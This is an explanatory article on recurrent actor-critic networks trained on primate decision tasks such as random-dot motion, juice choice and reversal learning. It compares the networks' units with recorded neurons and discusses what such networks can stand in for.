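# Recurrent actor-critic networks as stand-ins for recorded primate neurons, and what they can show about learned AI agents

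## The networks, the monkey tasks and the recordings

A recurrent actor-critic network is an artificial neural network that learns from reward which actions to choose. "Recurrent" means that its units feed back on one another, so its activity carries information from one moment to the next. "Actor-critic" means that one output, the actor, chooses actions, while another, the critic, predicts future reward and guides the learning. Some neuroscientists train these networks on tasks they also teach to monkeys, then study the networks to learn about the monkeys.

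While a monkey makes a decision, electrodes can record a few hundred of its neurons, occasionally a thousand, from a cortex that holds more than a billion. A trained network may have only a hundred units, and a researcher can read every unit at every instant, trace every connection and silence any part to see how the network's behavior changes. Song, Yang and Wang (2017), in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, trained networks of this kind on several well-known laboratory tasks, and named "incomplete access to relevant circuits" as the difficulty they hoped to get around. If a network solves the task the way the brain does, it can serve as a stand-in, meaning a model that researchers study in place of a system they cannot fully observe. Whether it does is hard to establish, because researchers can observe only a small part of the brain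 to compare it with.

### Three tasks

Much of this work uses the random-dot motion task. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) gave two monkeys a version of it in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*. The monkey first fixes its gaze on a central point. After a random delay of 0.25 to 0.7 seconds, two red targets appear, one to the left and one to the right. After another random delay, a small disc of flickering dots appears around the central point. Some of the dots drift together, left or right, and the rest jump at random.

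Coherence measures the strength of the common drift. It is the probability that a given dot moves in the direction of the drift instead of reappearing at a random place, and it ranged from 0 to 51.2 per cent. When the monkey is ready, it chooses a direction by shifting its gaze to one of the two targets. If the target matches the drift, the monkey gets juice. Otherwise it gets nothing and waits up to three seconds longer for the next trial. At zero coherence there is no correct answer, and either choice is rewarded half the time.

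Song and colleagues give the network numbers instead of a visual stimulus, so it starts roughly where the monkey's visual system finishes. Every 10 milliseconds, the network receives a fixation signal and two noisy values, the evidence for left and the evidence for right, and picks one of three actions: keep fixating, go left or go right. In their basic version, it must wait until the fixation signal switches off before choosing a side. A correct choice then brings a reward of 1 and a wrong choice 0, while an early response ends the trial with a reward of −1.

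In the economic choice task, the correct choice depends on how much each juice is worth to the chooser, which the screen doesn't show. The monkeys in *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* chose between varying amounts of two juices, A and B, and preferred A. A set of coloured squares on a monitor represented each offer. The experimenter wants to know the exchange rate between the juices. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of A and two drops of B, then A is worth two of B to that monkey, and its choices should follow from that. Recordings in this task usually come from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the underside of the frontal lobe. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* lists three groups of cells there: those that encode the value of an individual offer, the identity of the chosen juice,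 and the value of the chosen offer. For a network, the experimenters set the exchange rate. Song and colleagues made a unit of B worth a reward of 0.1 and, in one condition, a unit of A worth 2.2 times as much. The inputs gave only the type and amount of each juice, so the network had to learn from its rewards what each was worth.

The reversal learning task spreads a decision over many trials. In the experiment that Kim, Chow and Averbeck (2025) analysed in *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, a monkey saw two images side by side and looked at one of them to choose it. One option, which was a particular image in some blocks of trials and a particular side in others, was rewarded 70 per cent of the time, and the other 30 per cent. Somewhere near the middle of each 80-trial block, the two probabilities swapped without warning. A single missed reward is weak evidence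 of a swap, because the good option also goes unrewarded three times in ten. Three misses in a row on the same option are nearly thirteen times as likely if it has turned bad (a probability of 0.343) as if it is still the good one (0.027). The animal therefore has to keep track of outcomes from trial to trial while it looks at images, moves its eyes and collects its juice.

### What the electrodes catch

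Neurons signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses that a nearby electrode can pick up. *Emerging Penetrating Neural Electrodes* reports that an electrode can reliably tell neurons apart only within about 50 micrometres, a twentieth of a millimetre. Spikes come irregularly, so a single neuron's activity on a single trial looks like noise. Experimenters therefore repeat the trial many times, align the repetitions to an event such as the onset of the dots, and average them. The result is a firing rate, in spikes per second, as a function of time.

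Averaging neural activity across trials removes the differences between them, which may be the interesting part of a hard decision. The average firing rate in the lateral intraparietal area, a region of the parietal cortex involved in eye movements, ramps up smoothly during the random-dot task. Steinemann and colleagues recorded enough neurons at once to see activity on single trials, which meandered and spread apart, much as a running total of noisy evidence should. Earlier studies of this area had mostly selected neurons that responded to one of the two targets. The newer recordings included whatever neurons lay near the probe, and most of them responded to neither the targets nor the dots.

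A silicon needle 45 millimetres long made these recordings possible. It has 4,416 recording sites, of which 384 can work at a time. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (Trautmann, Hesse and colleagues, 2025) reports that it typically records 200 to 450 neurons in cortex. In the lateral intraparietal area it records 50 to 250, of which only 10 to 35 respond to the same choice target. The reversal experiment used eight electrode arrays in the prefrontal cortex of both hemispheres and recorded between 573 and 1,023 neurons at once, with a median of 706.

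These are large numbers by historical standards, but a rhesus monkey's cerebral cortex has about 1.7 billion neurons, according to *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*. The median session in the reversal experiment therefore covered about one in every 2.4 million cortical neurons. A fairer comparison would count only the neurons that take part in the decision, but that number is hard to obtain.

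The wiring is even harder to measure. Researchers can guess that two neurons are connected when one tends to fire a millisecond or two after the other, but the two may simply share an input. Trautmann and colleagues found about 111 pairs with this timing per session in the motor areas, under one per cent of the possible pairs.

### Recurrent networks

In a network all the wiring is on file. Each unit has an internal level of activation, x, and an output, r, which plays the part of a firing rate. At every time step t the unit computes a new level from its old one, from the outputs of the other units and from the outside input. In a slightly simplified form of the equations that Song and colleagues use, this reads:

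xₜ = (1 − α) xₜ₋₁ + α (W_rec rₜ₋₁ + W_in uₜ + b + noise)

rₜ = max(0, xₜ)

Here xₜ and rₜ list the levels and outputs of all the units at step t, and uₜ lists the inputs, such as the evidence for left and right. W_rec is the table of connection strengths, or weights, between units, W_in is the table of weights from the inputs to the units, and b is a constant offset for each unit. The number α sets how fast a unit forgets. It is the length of a time step divided by the unit's time constant, 10 milliseconds over 100, or 0.1. (The full version adds gates, learned controls that speed up or slow down each unit and turn its recurrent input up or down.)

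The recurrent term gives the network a memory. A unit on its own keeps 90% of its level at each step, so after one second (100 steps) less than 0.01% remains. To hold on to evidence for longer than that, the units have to sustain one another through W_rec, and training is largely a search for weights that let them do so. Song and colleagues' standard network has 100 units, and in the part that makes decisions each unit receives connections from only 10. They interpret each unit as the average firing rate of a group of neurons, so even by their account a unit does not correspond to a single recorded cell.

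### The actor and the critic

The actor's activity at each step produces one number zₖ for every possible action k. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these numbers into probabilities: the probability of action k is exp(zₖ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all actions j. The network then draws its action at random with those probabilities. The whole rule, from the inputs so far to a probability for each action, is the policy:

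π_θ(aₜ | u₁, …, uₜ)

This stands for the probability of taking action aₜ at step t, given all the inputs up to that step. The subscript θ stands for everything that training can change in the actor, chiefly its weights. Training aims to raise the expected return, the total reward that the policy earns in an average trial:

J(θ) = E[Σₜ ρₜ₊₁]

where ρₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, the sum Σₜ runs over all steps of the trial from 0 to the last step T, and E takes the average over all the ways a trial might go.

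Nobody tells the network which action was correct. It has only the reward, and the policy gradient is the recipe that turns reward into a change of weights. For one trial it is

Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | u₁, …, uₜ) × (Rₜ − vₜ)

∇ gives the direction in which to change θ so that the quantity after it rises fastest, so the first factor points towards weights that would make the action just taken more likely. Rₜ is the reward received from step t to the end of the trial, and vₜ is the critic's prediction of it. The difference between them, Rₜ − vₜ, determines how far the weights move in that direction, or in the opposite direction if it is negative. Actions therefore become more probable when they bring more reward than expected and less probable when they bring less (Jensen, 2023, *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*).

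In an example trial, the dots drift left, and at the time of choice the actor gives "left" a probability of 0.6, "right" 0.4 and further fixation practically nothing. The critic predicts a reward of 0.7. The network draws "left" and receives a reward of 1, so the surplus is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The gradient of log π with respect to the chosen action's softmax input is one minus that action's probability, here 0.4. The update therefore pushes the input for "left" up by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and the input for "right" down by the same amount. One full step of that size would raise the probability of "left" from 0.60 to about 0.66. Real training changes the network's weights rather than these inputs directly, and it does so in far smaller steps.

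If the network had drawn "right" instead, the reward would be 0, the surplus would be −0.7, and the same arithmetic would push "left" up by 0.42. Without the critic, this mistake would have produced no learning, because the push would be multiplied by a reward of 0, while the correct choice would have pushed "left" up by 0.4. Weighted by how often each choice occurs, the average push on "left" is 0.24 with or without the critic. The critic reduces the scatter of the pushes without changing their average direction, which is why Jensen presents the subtracted prediction, or baseline, as a way to make learning faster and steadier.

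The critic learns too, by shrinking its squared error over the trial:

L(φ) = (1 / (T + 1)) Σₜ (Rₜ − vₜ)²

where φ stands for the critic's own weights. In the example the error at the moment of choice is 0.3² = 0.09, and the critic shifts its prediction upwards. On trials with zero coherence it should settle near 0.5.

Jensen's guarantee that subtracting a baseline leaves the average direction of the learning update unchanged holds when the baseline does not depend on the action. Song and colleagues' critic is a second recurrent network that receives the actor's activity and selected actions. They acknowledge that this could in principle disrupt learning, because a critic that knew the action and predicted its reward perfectly would leave no difference between actual and predicted reward to learn from, even while the policy was still poor. They did not see this happen in their simulations.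 The critic can be removed after training because the actor performs the task without it.

It is debatable which part of the brain would correspond to the critic. Jensen describes research that places the actor in the dorsal striatum and the critic in the ventral striatum, both deep structures of the basal ganglia. Song and colleagues suggest the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex for the actor, and the orbitofrontal cortex or the basal ganglia for the critic.

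### Trained on the task or fitted to the recordings

The networks described so far are task-trained, meaning that they learn only to perform the task, and researchers use the neural recordings only for later comparison. If the networks' units then behave like neurons, that is a discovery, because the training did not require it. Task-trained networks need not learn from reward. Kim and colleagues trained their reversal networks by supervised learning, in which a network learns to reproduce outputs it is given. They took those outputs from a statistical model already known to capture when monkeys switch, so the training partly built in the resemblance in behaviour but not the resemblance in neural activity.

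A data-constrained network, by contrast, is trained to reproduce the recorded activity itself. It should match the recordings it was fitted to, so it has to be tested on held-out data. Its advantage is that it models a particular brain. Kim and colleagues concede that comparing task-trained networks with prefrontal neurons does not directly reveal the dynamics of the prefrontal cortex, and they suggest studying those dynamics with models fitted to the spikes.

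Some models combine a trained network with recorded neural activity. The recurrent actor-critic in *Choice-selective sequences dominate in cortical relative to thalamic inputs to NAc* learned by reinforcement, but its critic took as input the recorded activity of cortical neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum.

Researchers who find something inside either kind of network usually want to use it to learn about something else. One inference is from the network to the brain. If the network holds a running total of evidence in a certain way, perhaps the monkey's neurons do too, including the ones no electrode reached. Another inference is from the network to other AI agents, since a recurrent actor-critic is itself a learned agent, though a tiny one. The other agent, called the target agent, may have a different architecture, training history and task, and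 it is not obvious that the network's similarity to monkey neurons supports the second inference.

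## Neural features that trained networks have reproduced

A neural feature is a measured property of neural activity, such as a firing rate that climbs as evidence comes in. A network that stands in for a monkey's neurons should share at least some of the features recorded in them. Several groups have found many such features in trained networks. The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers checked the resemblance. Often they compare a plot of one unit with a published plot of neurons by eye. Sometimes they compute a statistic over all the units, such as the share that respond to a certain variable, which is a stricter test if someone has computed the same statistic for the neurons. Only one of the four main studies had the neural recordings themselves, from the same task, and quantified the similarity.

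### Ramping activity

During the random-dot task, neural activity in the lateral intraparietal area rises more steeply when more of the dots move together. Song and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a decision network (the actor) of 100 gated units, which they paired with a separate value network (the critic) of another 100.

Starting from random connections, these networks had learned the core of the task after about 2,000 trials and reached the target accuracy after about 7,000. Like monkeys, they did better when the stimulus lasted longer, as expected of a system that keeps adding up evidence. When Song and colleagues sorted a unit's activity by coherence, it ramped with a slope that depended on the strength of the evidence. The comparison with monkey neurons is by eye, since they plot one example unit and refer the reader to published monkey recordings.

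*Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (Wispinski, Stone and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works from images rather than from evidence already reduced to two numbers. At each step the agent receives the four latest frames of a film of moving dots, 55 pixels square. A convolutional layer slides 64 small learned filters over the frames and adds up each filter's output across the whole image. The resulting 64 numbers go to 128 recurrent units of a type called LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM unit copies its internal state from one step to the next by default, and learned gates control what it erases, adds and passes on. After one more layer the network splits into an actor, which chooses left, right or wait, and a critic. Wispinski and colleagues trained the network with proximal policy optimisation, a common form of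 actor-critic learning that limits how far a single update can shift the policy, and repeated the training from ten random starting points.

They treat the 64 filter sums as a rough counterpart of the middle temporal area, where neurons fire at a steady rate that reflects the current motion on the screen. The recurrent units are the counterpart of the lateral intraparietal area, where the motion determines how fast the firing rate changes. To test the first analogy, they regressed each filter's activity on coherence, separately for leftward and rightward motion, and counted the filter if either relationship was significant at the 5 per cent level. On average, 75 per cent of the filters met this criterion, and 63.3 per cent of all filters were significant for both directions. The test is lenient, since a unit unrelated to the dots would meet the criterion about one time in ten, but 75 per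 cent is far above that rate.

The figure for the recurrent units, 72.9 per cent, is harder to interpret. Wispinski and colleagues ran the same regression on the change in a unit's activity between the onset of the dots and the first full step of motion. They call this change accumulation, but a unit that merely copied the current motion, without keeping a running total, would also change more over that step when the coherence was high. The figure is therefore the share of units whose early response depends on the strength of the motion, and it does not show whether those units go on to add up evidence. The plots of single units offer some evidence that they do, because activity climbs gradually until the agent responds. The monkey plots beside them come from a 2007 review by Gold and Shadlen, so this comparison, too, is by eye.

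A control in the study by Wispinski and colleagues shows that the trained agents' accuracy can't be taken as further evidence that they combined several samples of motion. The inference came from comparing the agents with a hand-built model that had exact information about what moving dots look like and added up the motion over a fixed number of steps. The model got 80.3 per cent of trials right with one step, 86.2 per cent with two and 89.1 per cent with three, while the agents averaged 93.3 per cent.

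### Agents without recurrence or without noise

In that control, Wispinski and colleagues replaced the LSTM layer with an ordinary layer that had the same number of units but no feedback, and trained nine agents. These agents learned faster than the recurrent ones and comfortably beat the 80.3 per cent mark. Their choices and response times depended on coherence in much the same way. But inside these networks, information about the decision appeared only on the step before the response, rather than building up gradually as it did in the recurrent agents.

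The likely explanation is a strategy called extrema detection, in which the agent waits for a single sample that is strong enough and then answers, without adding samples together. This strategy can beat 80.3 per cent because the agent chooses which sample to act on, while the hand-built model has to use the first one. High accuracy therefore doesn't prove that an agent accumulates evidence, and the case that the recurrent agents do so rests mainly on the activity of their units.

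For the second control, nine agents kept their recurrent units but trained only on dots that all moved together, at 100 per cent coherence. On average, they performed no better than the one-step model, and the difference was far from significant. A single step of noiseless dots is enough to tell left from right, so the agents could succeed in training without learning to combine steps. Wispinski and colleagues conclude that accumulation reliably emerges only in agents that have recurrent units and train in a noisy environment.

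Ramping depends on conditions that the network shares with the animal, so not every network that learns the task will show it. This is encouraging in one way for anyone who wants to use such a network as a stand-in. Wispinski and colleagues identified two of these conditions, recurrence and noise, but the evidence is uneven because they looked inside the agents for recurrence and relied on accuracy for noise.

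### Changes of mind

On a single trial, a monkey may lean left for a moment and then go right. Researchers have found such reversals in recordings by training a decoder, a formula that predicts the animal's choice from its neural activity. Wispinski and colleagues did the same with their agent. Their decoder gives each recurrent unit a weight β and adds up the activities r:

DV = log [P(right) / P(left)] = β₀ + Σᵢ βᵢ rᵢ(t)

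The decision variable (DV) is positive when the activity at time t points to a rightward choice and negative when it points to a leftward one. The researchers fitted the weights to the activity at the moment of response and applied them to every earlier step. They counted a change of mind when the DV stayed at least 10 units to one side of neutral for four steps in a row and the agent then chose the other side. Because the DV is a logarithm, 10 units is a factor of about 22,000 in the odds, but four steps took only about 22 milliseconds.

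Changes of mind were more common when the dots were hard to read, and they corrected errors more often than they introduced them. Researchers decoding neural activity in monkeys have found both patterns. The monkey data are again published figures, from a 2021 experiment by Peixoto and colleagues. The monkeys had to wait for a cue before responding, whereas the agent could respond whenever it was ready. The agent's results come from one representative network, although Wispinski and colleagues report that the results extend to all the models they analysed.

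Wispinski and colleagues also trained agents to answer by controlling the forces at the shoulder and elbow of a simulated arm, and asked 13 people to reach for targets in a similar task. Both people and agents sometimes set off towards one target and swerved to the other. Swerves that corrected a mistake clearly outnumbered swerves that introduced one in people, but in agents the difference only just reached significance (p = 0.048, one-tailed). The 13 people were the only primates the team tested, and all its monkey comparisons use figures adapted from earlier papers.

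### Confidence

After each reach, the people marked their confidence on a line from 0 to 100 per cent. The agents can't report confidence, so Wispinski and colleagues instead used the critic's output from just before the simulated finger touched the target. This output rose and fell with coherence in the same way as the human ratings. The rewards help explain the resemblance. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so a critic that predicts reward well also predicts the probability of being right, which is lower for hard stimuli. Human confidence behaves much like an estimate of the same probability.

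Song and colleagues had already found something similar in their value network. Before the dots appeared, its output was the same on all trials and close to the overall reward rate. As evidence arrived, the outputs diverged across trials. Strong evidence for either left or right raised the output, so the critic was computing something like the absolute value of the running total of the evidence.

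They also set a more demanding test, a version of the dot task with a wager, in which the network has to act on its confidence. On a random half of the trials, a third option appears during the delay after the dots disappear. Choosing it always gives a reward, but only 0.7 times as large as the reward for a correct answer. To maximise reward, the network should choose it whenever its chance of being right is below 70 per cent. Nothing signals in advance whether the option will appear, so the network has to judge the dots on every trial.

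The trained network took the sure option more often when the coherence was low or the stimulus short. It also answered more accurately when it turned down the sure option than when the option never appeared. This second pattern is more telling, because a network that went by the difficulty of the stimulus alone would have been equally accurate on both kinds of trial when difficulty was equal. The network must have used something about the individual trial, such as how clearly that sample of noise had favoured one side. Monkeys show both patterns, and researchers interpret them the same way in monkeys. The network's overall rate of choosing the sure option is weaker evidence, because Song and colleagues stopped training only once that rate was between 40 and 50 per cent.

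The neural evidence for the wager comes from only one example unit. When the network took the sure option, the unit's firing lay between its levels for its preferred and non-preferred choices, as an undecided unit's should.

### Mixed selectivity

Neurons in the prefrontal cortex rarely respond to only one thing. A single cell's firing may depend on the direction of some dots, their colour and the choice the animal is about to make. Song and colleagues found this property, called mixed selectivity, in their decision networks on several tasks.

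In one of these tasks, which monkeys have also learned, the dots have both a colour and a direction of motion, and a cue tells the subject which to judge. The network learned to use the relevant property and ignore the other. Its units responded to combinations of motion, colour, context and choice. In another task, taken from experiments on rats, the network judged whether a series of flashes, clicks or both came faster than 12.5 per second. Some of its 150 units responded to the choice, some to the type of signal, and many to both.

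The flashes and clicks also allow a check on behaviour against theory. If σ measures how imprecise a judgement is, then the best possible way of combining sight and hearing satisfies

1/σ²(sight) + 1/σ²(hearing) = 1/σ²(both)

If a network combines sight and hearing optimally, 1/σ² for sight plus 1/σ² for hearing equals 1/σ² for both signals together. In the main network, σ was 2.124 for sight, 2.099 for hearing and 1.451 for both, so the sum was 0.449 and the combined value was 0.475. The two values agreed to within about 10 per cent in all six networks that Song and colleagues trained. Rats also come close to this optimum.

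A third task tests working memory. Monkeys feel a vibration, wait three seconds, feel another and report which had the higher frequency. During the wait, some units in the network were more active when the first frequency was higher, and others were less active. The details varied a great deal from unit to unit. Neurons recorded in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex vary in the same way.

It is unclear how much these similarities should count as evidence. In comments that *eLife* published with the replies of Song and colleagues, one referee objected that "many models could produce mixed selectivity" and that the paper never measured how common it was. The objection is a good one, because each unit in a recurrent network adds up signals from several others, so it will usually respond to several variables unless something in the training keeps them apart. A real test would need a count, for example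 of how many units respond to both motion and colour, compared with how many neurons do.

Song and colleagues replied that these tasks were a sanity check, meant to show that networks can learn from reward alone what earlier networks had learned from being shown the answers. They accepted that the biological constraints on their networks are weak. But they thought the resemblance should not be dismissed, because they could see no simple reason why a network trained this way had to develop activity like a monkey's. In the paper, they concede that when whole populations are compared more closely, the networks show "many, but not all" of the features in the recordings.

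### Value

Song and colleagues were most struck by a result from the critic, or value network, in an economic choice task. They trained networks to choose between two juices and examined the critic in the half second before each choice. Roughly 60 per cent of its active units followed the value of one of the offers, 20 per cent followed the value of the chosen offer, and 20 per cent followed the choice alone. Researchers have found the same three groups in recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex.

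This grouping is more specific than mixed selectivity. Song and colleagues did not specify the groups or change the architecture for this task, although they did increase the value network's initial input weights tenfold. The network's choices also closely matched the relative values of the juices. When the rewards made one unit of juice A worth 2.2 units of juice B, the choices implied an exchange rate of 2.0, and when the rewards made it worth 4.1, the choices implied 4.0.

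Still, part of the result follows from the critic's function. To predict the reward, the critic has to estimate what each offer is worth and which one the network will choose, and the decision network already supplies it with information about the coming choice. Song and colleagues also report percentages only for the network, without comparing them to those in monkeys. Despite the similar tuning, the critic takes no part in the choice, whereas one of the orbitofrontal studies described earlier concluded that the monkey's orbitofrontal cortex contributes to comparing the offers.

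### Learning with frozen weights

In the economic choice task, the value of each juice stays the same, and the network learns it slowly by changing its weights. In other tasks, the better option keeps changing, and monkeys adjust within a few trials. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) proposed that the prefrontal cortex makes these adjustments through its activity, without needing to change its connections on each trial. Their demonstration used a recurrent actor-critic network of 48 LSTM units, in which the actor and the critic share the recurrent units and differ only in their outputs.

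At each step the network receives what is on the screen, its last action and its last reward. It trains on thousands of short episodes. In the simplest task, each episode offers a left and a right lever, whose reward probabilities stay fixed during the episode and are redrawn for the next. After training, Wang and colleagues freeze the weights and give the network new episodes. It tries both levers and gradually settles on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms designed for this problem.

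The network can do so because each trial's outcome is an input to the next. Suppose it has just pulled left and won. The signals for "left" and "reward" shift the activity of the recurrent LSTM units, which carry the shift forward, and the actor turns it into a slightly higher probability of pulling left again. Another win adds to the shift, and a loss partly reverses it. Wang and colleagues plotted the activity of the 48 units in the two directions along which it varied most. The activity started near the middle and drifted, trial by trial, towards one end if left was the better lever and towards the other if right was, so its position recorded the evidence so far. Training had changed the weights so that the network's activity carries out a learning rule.

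That rule can also suit the training environment better than the rule that produced it. When Wang and colleagues trained the network on two levers whose reward probabilities always added up to 1, a loss on the left lever became evidence for the right one, and the network found the better lever sooner. They call this arrangement meta-reinforcement learning. In their theory, dopamine drives slow changes in the connections, while fast learning takes place in the activity of the prefrontal cortex and the connected parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus.

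They compared this with three sets of monkey data. The first comes from monkeys that chose between two targets. The probability that a target would pay was

p = 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹

where p₀ is its baseline and n the number of trials since the monkey last chose it. A poor target with a baseline of 0.1 pays 10 per cent of the time if the monkey keeps choosing it, but 41 per cent after four trials of neglect, so it is worth an occasional visit. Monkeys divide their choices roughly in proportion to what each target yields, and the trained network did too, even for baseline probabilities that Wang and colleagues had left out of its training.

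Tsutsui and colleagues had recorded from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex during this task and found neurons that encode the last action, the last reward, the combination of the two, and the current value of a target. Wang and colleagues found units in their network that encode each of these variables. For the neurons, the published figure gives the proportion that encode each variable, while for the network, Wang and colleagues give the average strength of the correlation across units. These statistics show that all four signals are present in both, but not whether they are equally common.

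The second comparison concerns dopamine neurons. As Jensen explains, the established theory is that they signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, although recent experiments have challenged the simple version of this theory. In the experiment that Wang and colleagues used, one of two targets gives a reward and the other doesn't, and they occasionally swap. After a monkey discovers the swap on one target, it infers that the other has changed too, and its dopamine neurons respond differently to that target the next time it appears, before the monkey has any new experience with it.

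The network's prediction errors did the same. Its activity represented which target was currently the good one. A single surprising outcome flipped that representation, and the critic's predictions for both targets changed with it. Unlike the network, the dopamine neurons responded more weakly when the change was only inferred. Wang and colleagues point out that recordings from the lateral habenula, a small structure that feeds into the dopamine system, match the network more closely.

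The third comparison is with behavior rather than neurons. In a classic experiment by Harlow, monkeys chose between two objects, one of which always hid food, and the pair changed every six trials. At first they learned each pair slowly, but after long practice they needed only one trial to know which object to pick for the remaining five. A larger version of the network, with 256 units and images as input, produced similar learning curves. These curves average only the 14 networks, out of 50, that reached the best performance, so they show what this kind of network can learn rather than what it usually learns.

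Other simulations in the study concern people and rats. In one, about 37 per cent of the network's units tracked how quickly the reward probabilities were changing, and brain scans had found activity tracking the same quantity in the human prefrontal cortex. In all the simulations, Wang and colleagues aimed for "robust qualitative effects" and did not adjust the network to fit the data. This makes for a weaker test, since a qualitative effect is easier to match than a number, but it also rules out parameter tuning as an explanation for the resemblance.

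### A network beside recordings from the same task

Márton, Schultz and Averbeck (2020) could make a closer comparison in *Learning to select actions shapes recurrent dynamics in the corticostriatal system* because they had neural recordings. Two monkeys had learned eight sequences of three eye movements each. One sequence was correct at a time, and the monkeys had to find it by trial and error. After eight correct runs, the correct sequence changed without warning. Averbeck's group had recorded neurons during this task, and the 2020 paper used 479 units from the lateral prefrontal cortex and 365 from the dorsal striatum.

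The model has two recurrent networks, one for the striatum and one for the prefrontal cortex. The striatal network, with 1,300 units, receives the actions and rewards and outputs a value for each of the ten possible movements. The prefrontal network, with 1,000 units, receives these values and selects the next movement. The two networks roughly correspond to a critic and an actor, but they were trained differently from a standard actor-critic model. Márton and colleagues fitted a standard reinforcement-learning formula to the monkeys' choices to estimate how the animals valued each movement. They then used supervised learning to train the networks to reproduce those values and choices, including the mistakes. When the model later ran on its own, it made errors about as often as the monkeys, which is a check that the training worked rather than a discovery.

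The neural activity played no part in training the networks. Márton and colleagues compared this activity with the networks using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of units and of neurons that rise and fall together most closely. The average correlation was 0.71 for the prefrontal cortex and 0.65 for the striatum. Untrained networks that received the same inputs reached 0.59 and 0.56, so much of the agreement does not depend on learning, presumably because the inputs already follow the timing of the task. Training added 0.12 for the prefrontal cortex and 0.09 for the striatum. This gain was statistically reliable for the first seven of the ten combinations, and ten networks with different starting weights gave similar results.

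They also followed how the activity changed as the animals worked out the correct sequence. Each sequence traces a path through the space of all the neurons' firing rates. As accuracy rose from 50 per cent at the start of a block to about 90 per cent, the paths for different sequences moved further apart in both brain areas and both networks. The networks were not directly trained to separate the paths. In both the monkeys' prefrontal cortex and the prefrontal network, the paths also fell into two clusters, according to whether the sequence ended in the upper or lower half of the visual field. This resemblance is weaker evidence, because the network was trained to report that distinction in one of its outputs.

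Each path became more compact with learning in both the monkeys' striatum and the striatal network. The one clear mismatch was in the prefrontal cortex, where the network showed this trend more clearly than the monkeys' neurons, in which it was not significant. Márton and colleagues suggest that signals from the striatum may need further processing, which their model leaves out, on their way to the cortex.

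The researchers then started the networks' activity from many different points, held the inputs constant and watched where it settled, which no one could do with the recordings. Each sequence had its own resting point. As the networks learned, these points moved apart and the barrier between them grew, making the activity less likely to slip from the right sequence into a wrong one. If the brain works in the same way, this would explain why the recorded paths separate, but so far the resting points and the barrier have been shown only in the networks.

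The comparison is limited because Márton and colleagues pooled neurons from different days and from both animals, and averaged their activity over repeated trials. The population activity they compared with the model therefore never occurred in one brain at one time.

### Features and types of comparison

| Study | Neural feature | Type of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Ramping with the strength of evidence | By eye: an example unit and published recordings |
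| Song and colleagues | Mixed selectivity | By eye: example units, no count |
| Song and colleagues | Intermediate firing when the network takes the sure option | By eye: one example unit, alongside a match in behaviour |
| Song and colleagues | Units for offer value, chosen value and choice | Percentages for the network only; the same groups in published recordings |
| Wang and colleagues | Prefrontal coding of past actions, rewards and value | By statistic, but a different one for neurons and units |
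| Wang and colleagues | Dopamine responses to inferred value | By eye: published response curves |
| Márton and colleagues | Population activity in prefrontal cortex and striatum | Recordings of the same task: canonical correlation, with untrained networks as a baseline |
| Márton and colleagues | Paths for different sequences moving apart with learning | Recordings of the same task: the same kind of distance measure for both |
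| Wispinski and colleagues | Units that track momentary motion or build up with it | Percentages for the agents only; by eye against published figures |
| Wispinski and colleagues | Changes of mind decoded from activity | Similar decoding method; by eye against published figures |
| Wispinski and colleagues | Critic output that resembles confidence | By eye: ratings from the study's own human volunteers, no neurons |

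## What it means for a network to stand in for neurons

Ramping units, units tuned to value, and changes of mind all appear in trained networks. How much a researcher can conclude from this depends on how the network is used. There are at least four such uses, and some require a much closer resemblance to the brain than others.

### Four uses

The least demanding use of a network is as a source of hypotheses. A researcher trains a network, works out how it solves the task and asks whether the brain might do the same. One such hypothesis comes from the barrier that Márton and colleagues found between the resting points of their networks. The network doesn't have to resemble the brain beforehand, because the claim is only that the brain might work this way, and new recordings can settle the matter later. It does help to have networks that solve the task in different ways. Qian and Pehlevan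 (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained 40 ordinary networks to add up evidence, and all 40 did it in the same way, so together they supplied only one hypothesis.

A network can also help to explain why a neural feature arises, by showing that one should expect the feature given a particular task, set of components and way of learning. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, compare this to explaining a fin by the demands of swimming. One of their examples is the first visual area of the cortex, where many cells respond to edges. Olshausen and Field optimised a one-layer network to transmit images with as little activity as possible, and edge-like filters emerged without anyone building them in. Researchers can test such an explanation by changing the conditions, as Wispinski and colleagues did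 when they removed recurrence and the gradual build-up disappeared. The network must share with the brain both the feature and the conditions that produce it, but it can differ in other ways. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* points out that people who believe deep networks explain vision can readily accept that the explanation is incomplete.

The most ambitious use of such a network is to substitute for measurements that nobody made. Researchers then use it to make claims about a particular brain, such as what the unrecorded neurons were doing while the monkey decided. In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Serre and Pavlick (2025) discuss an extreme version, the digital twin, which would contain a simulator whose output no test could distinguish from an individual's real neural activity. Researchers could experiment on the twin instead of the individual. Serre and Pavlick warn that even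 this would succeed only at prediction. They cite a model trained on simulated orbits that predicted the orbits very accurately but failed on related physics problems, apparently because it had not learned the law of gravity.

Finally, researchers can use a network to test methods of analysis. *Exploring weight initialization, diversity of solutions, and degradation in recurrent neural networks* (2019) lists this use alongside the search for hypotheses. Because researchers can inspect every connection in the network, they can compare a method's answer with the truth. A wrong answer casts doubt on the method whether or not the network resembles a brain. A correct one gives some reason to trust the method on brains too, but only if the network shares the properties that the method relies on, such as how noisy the activity is.

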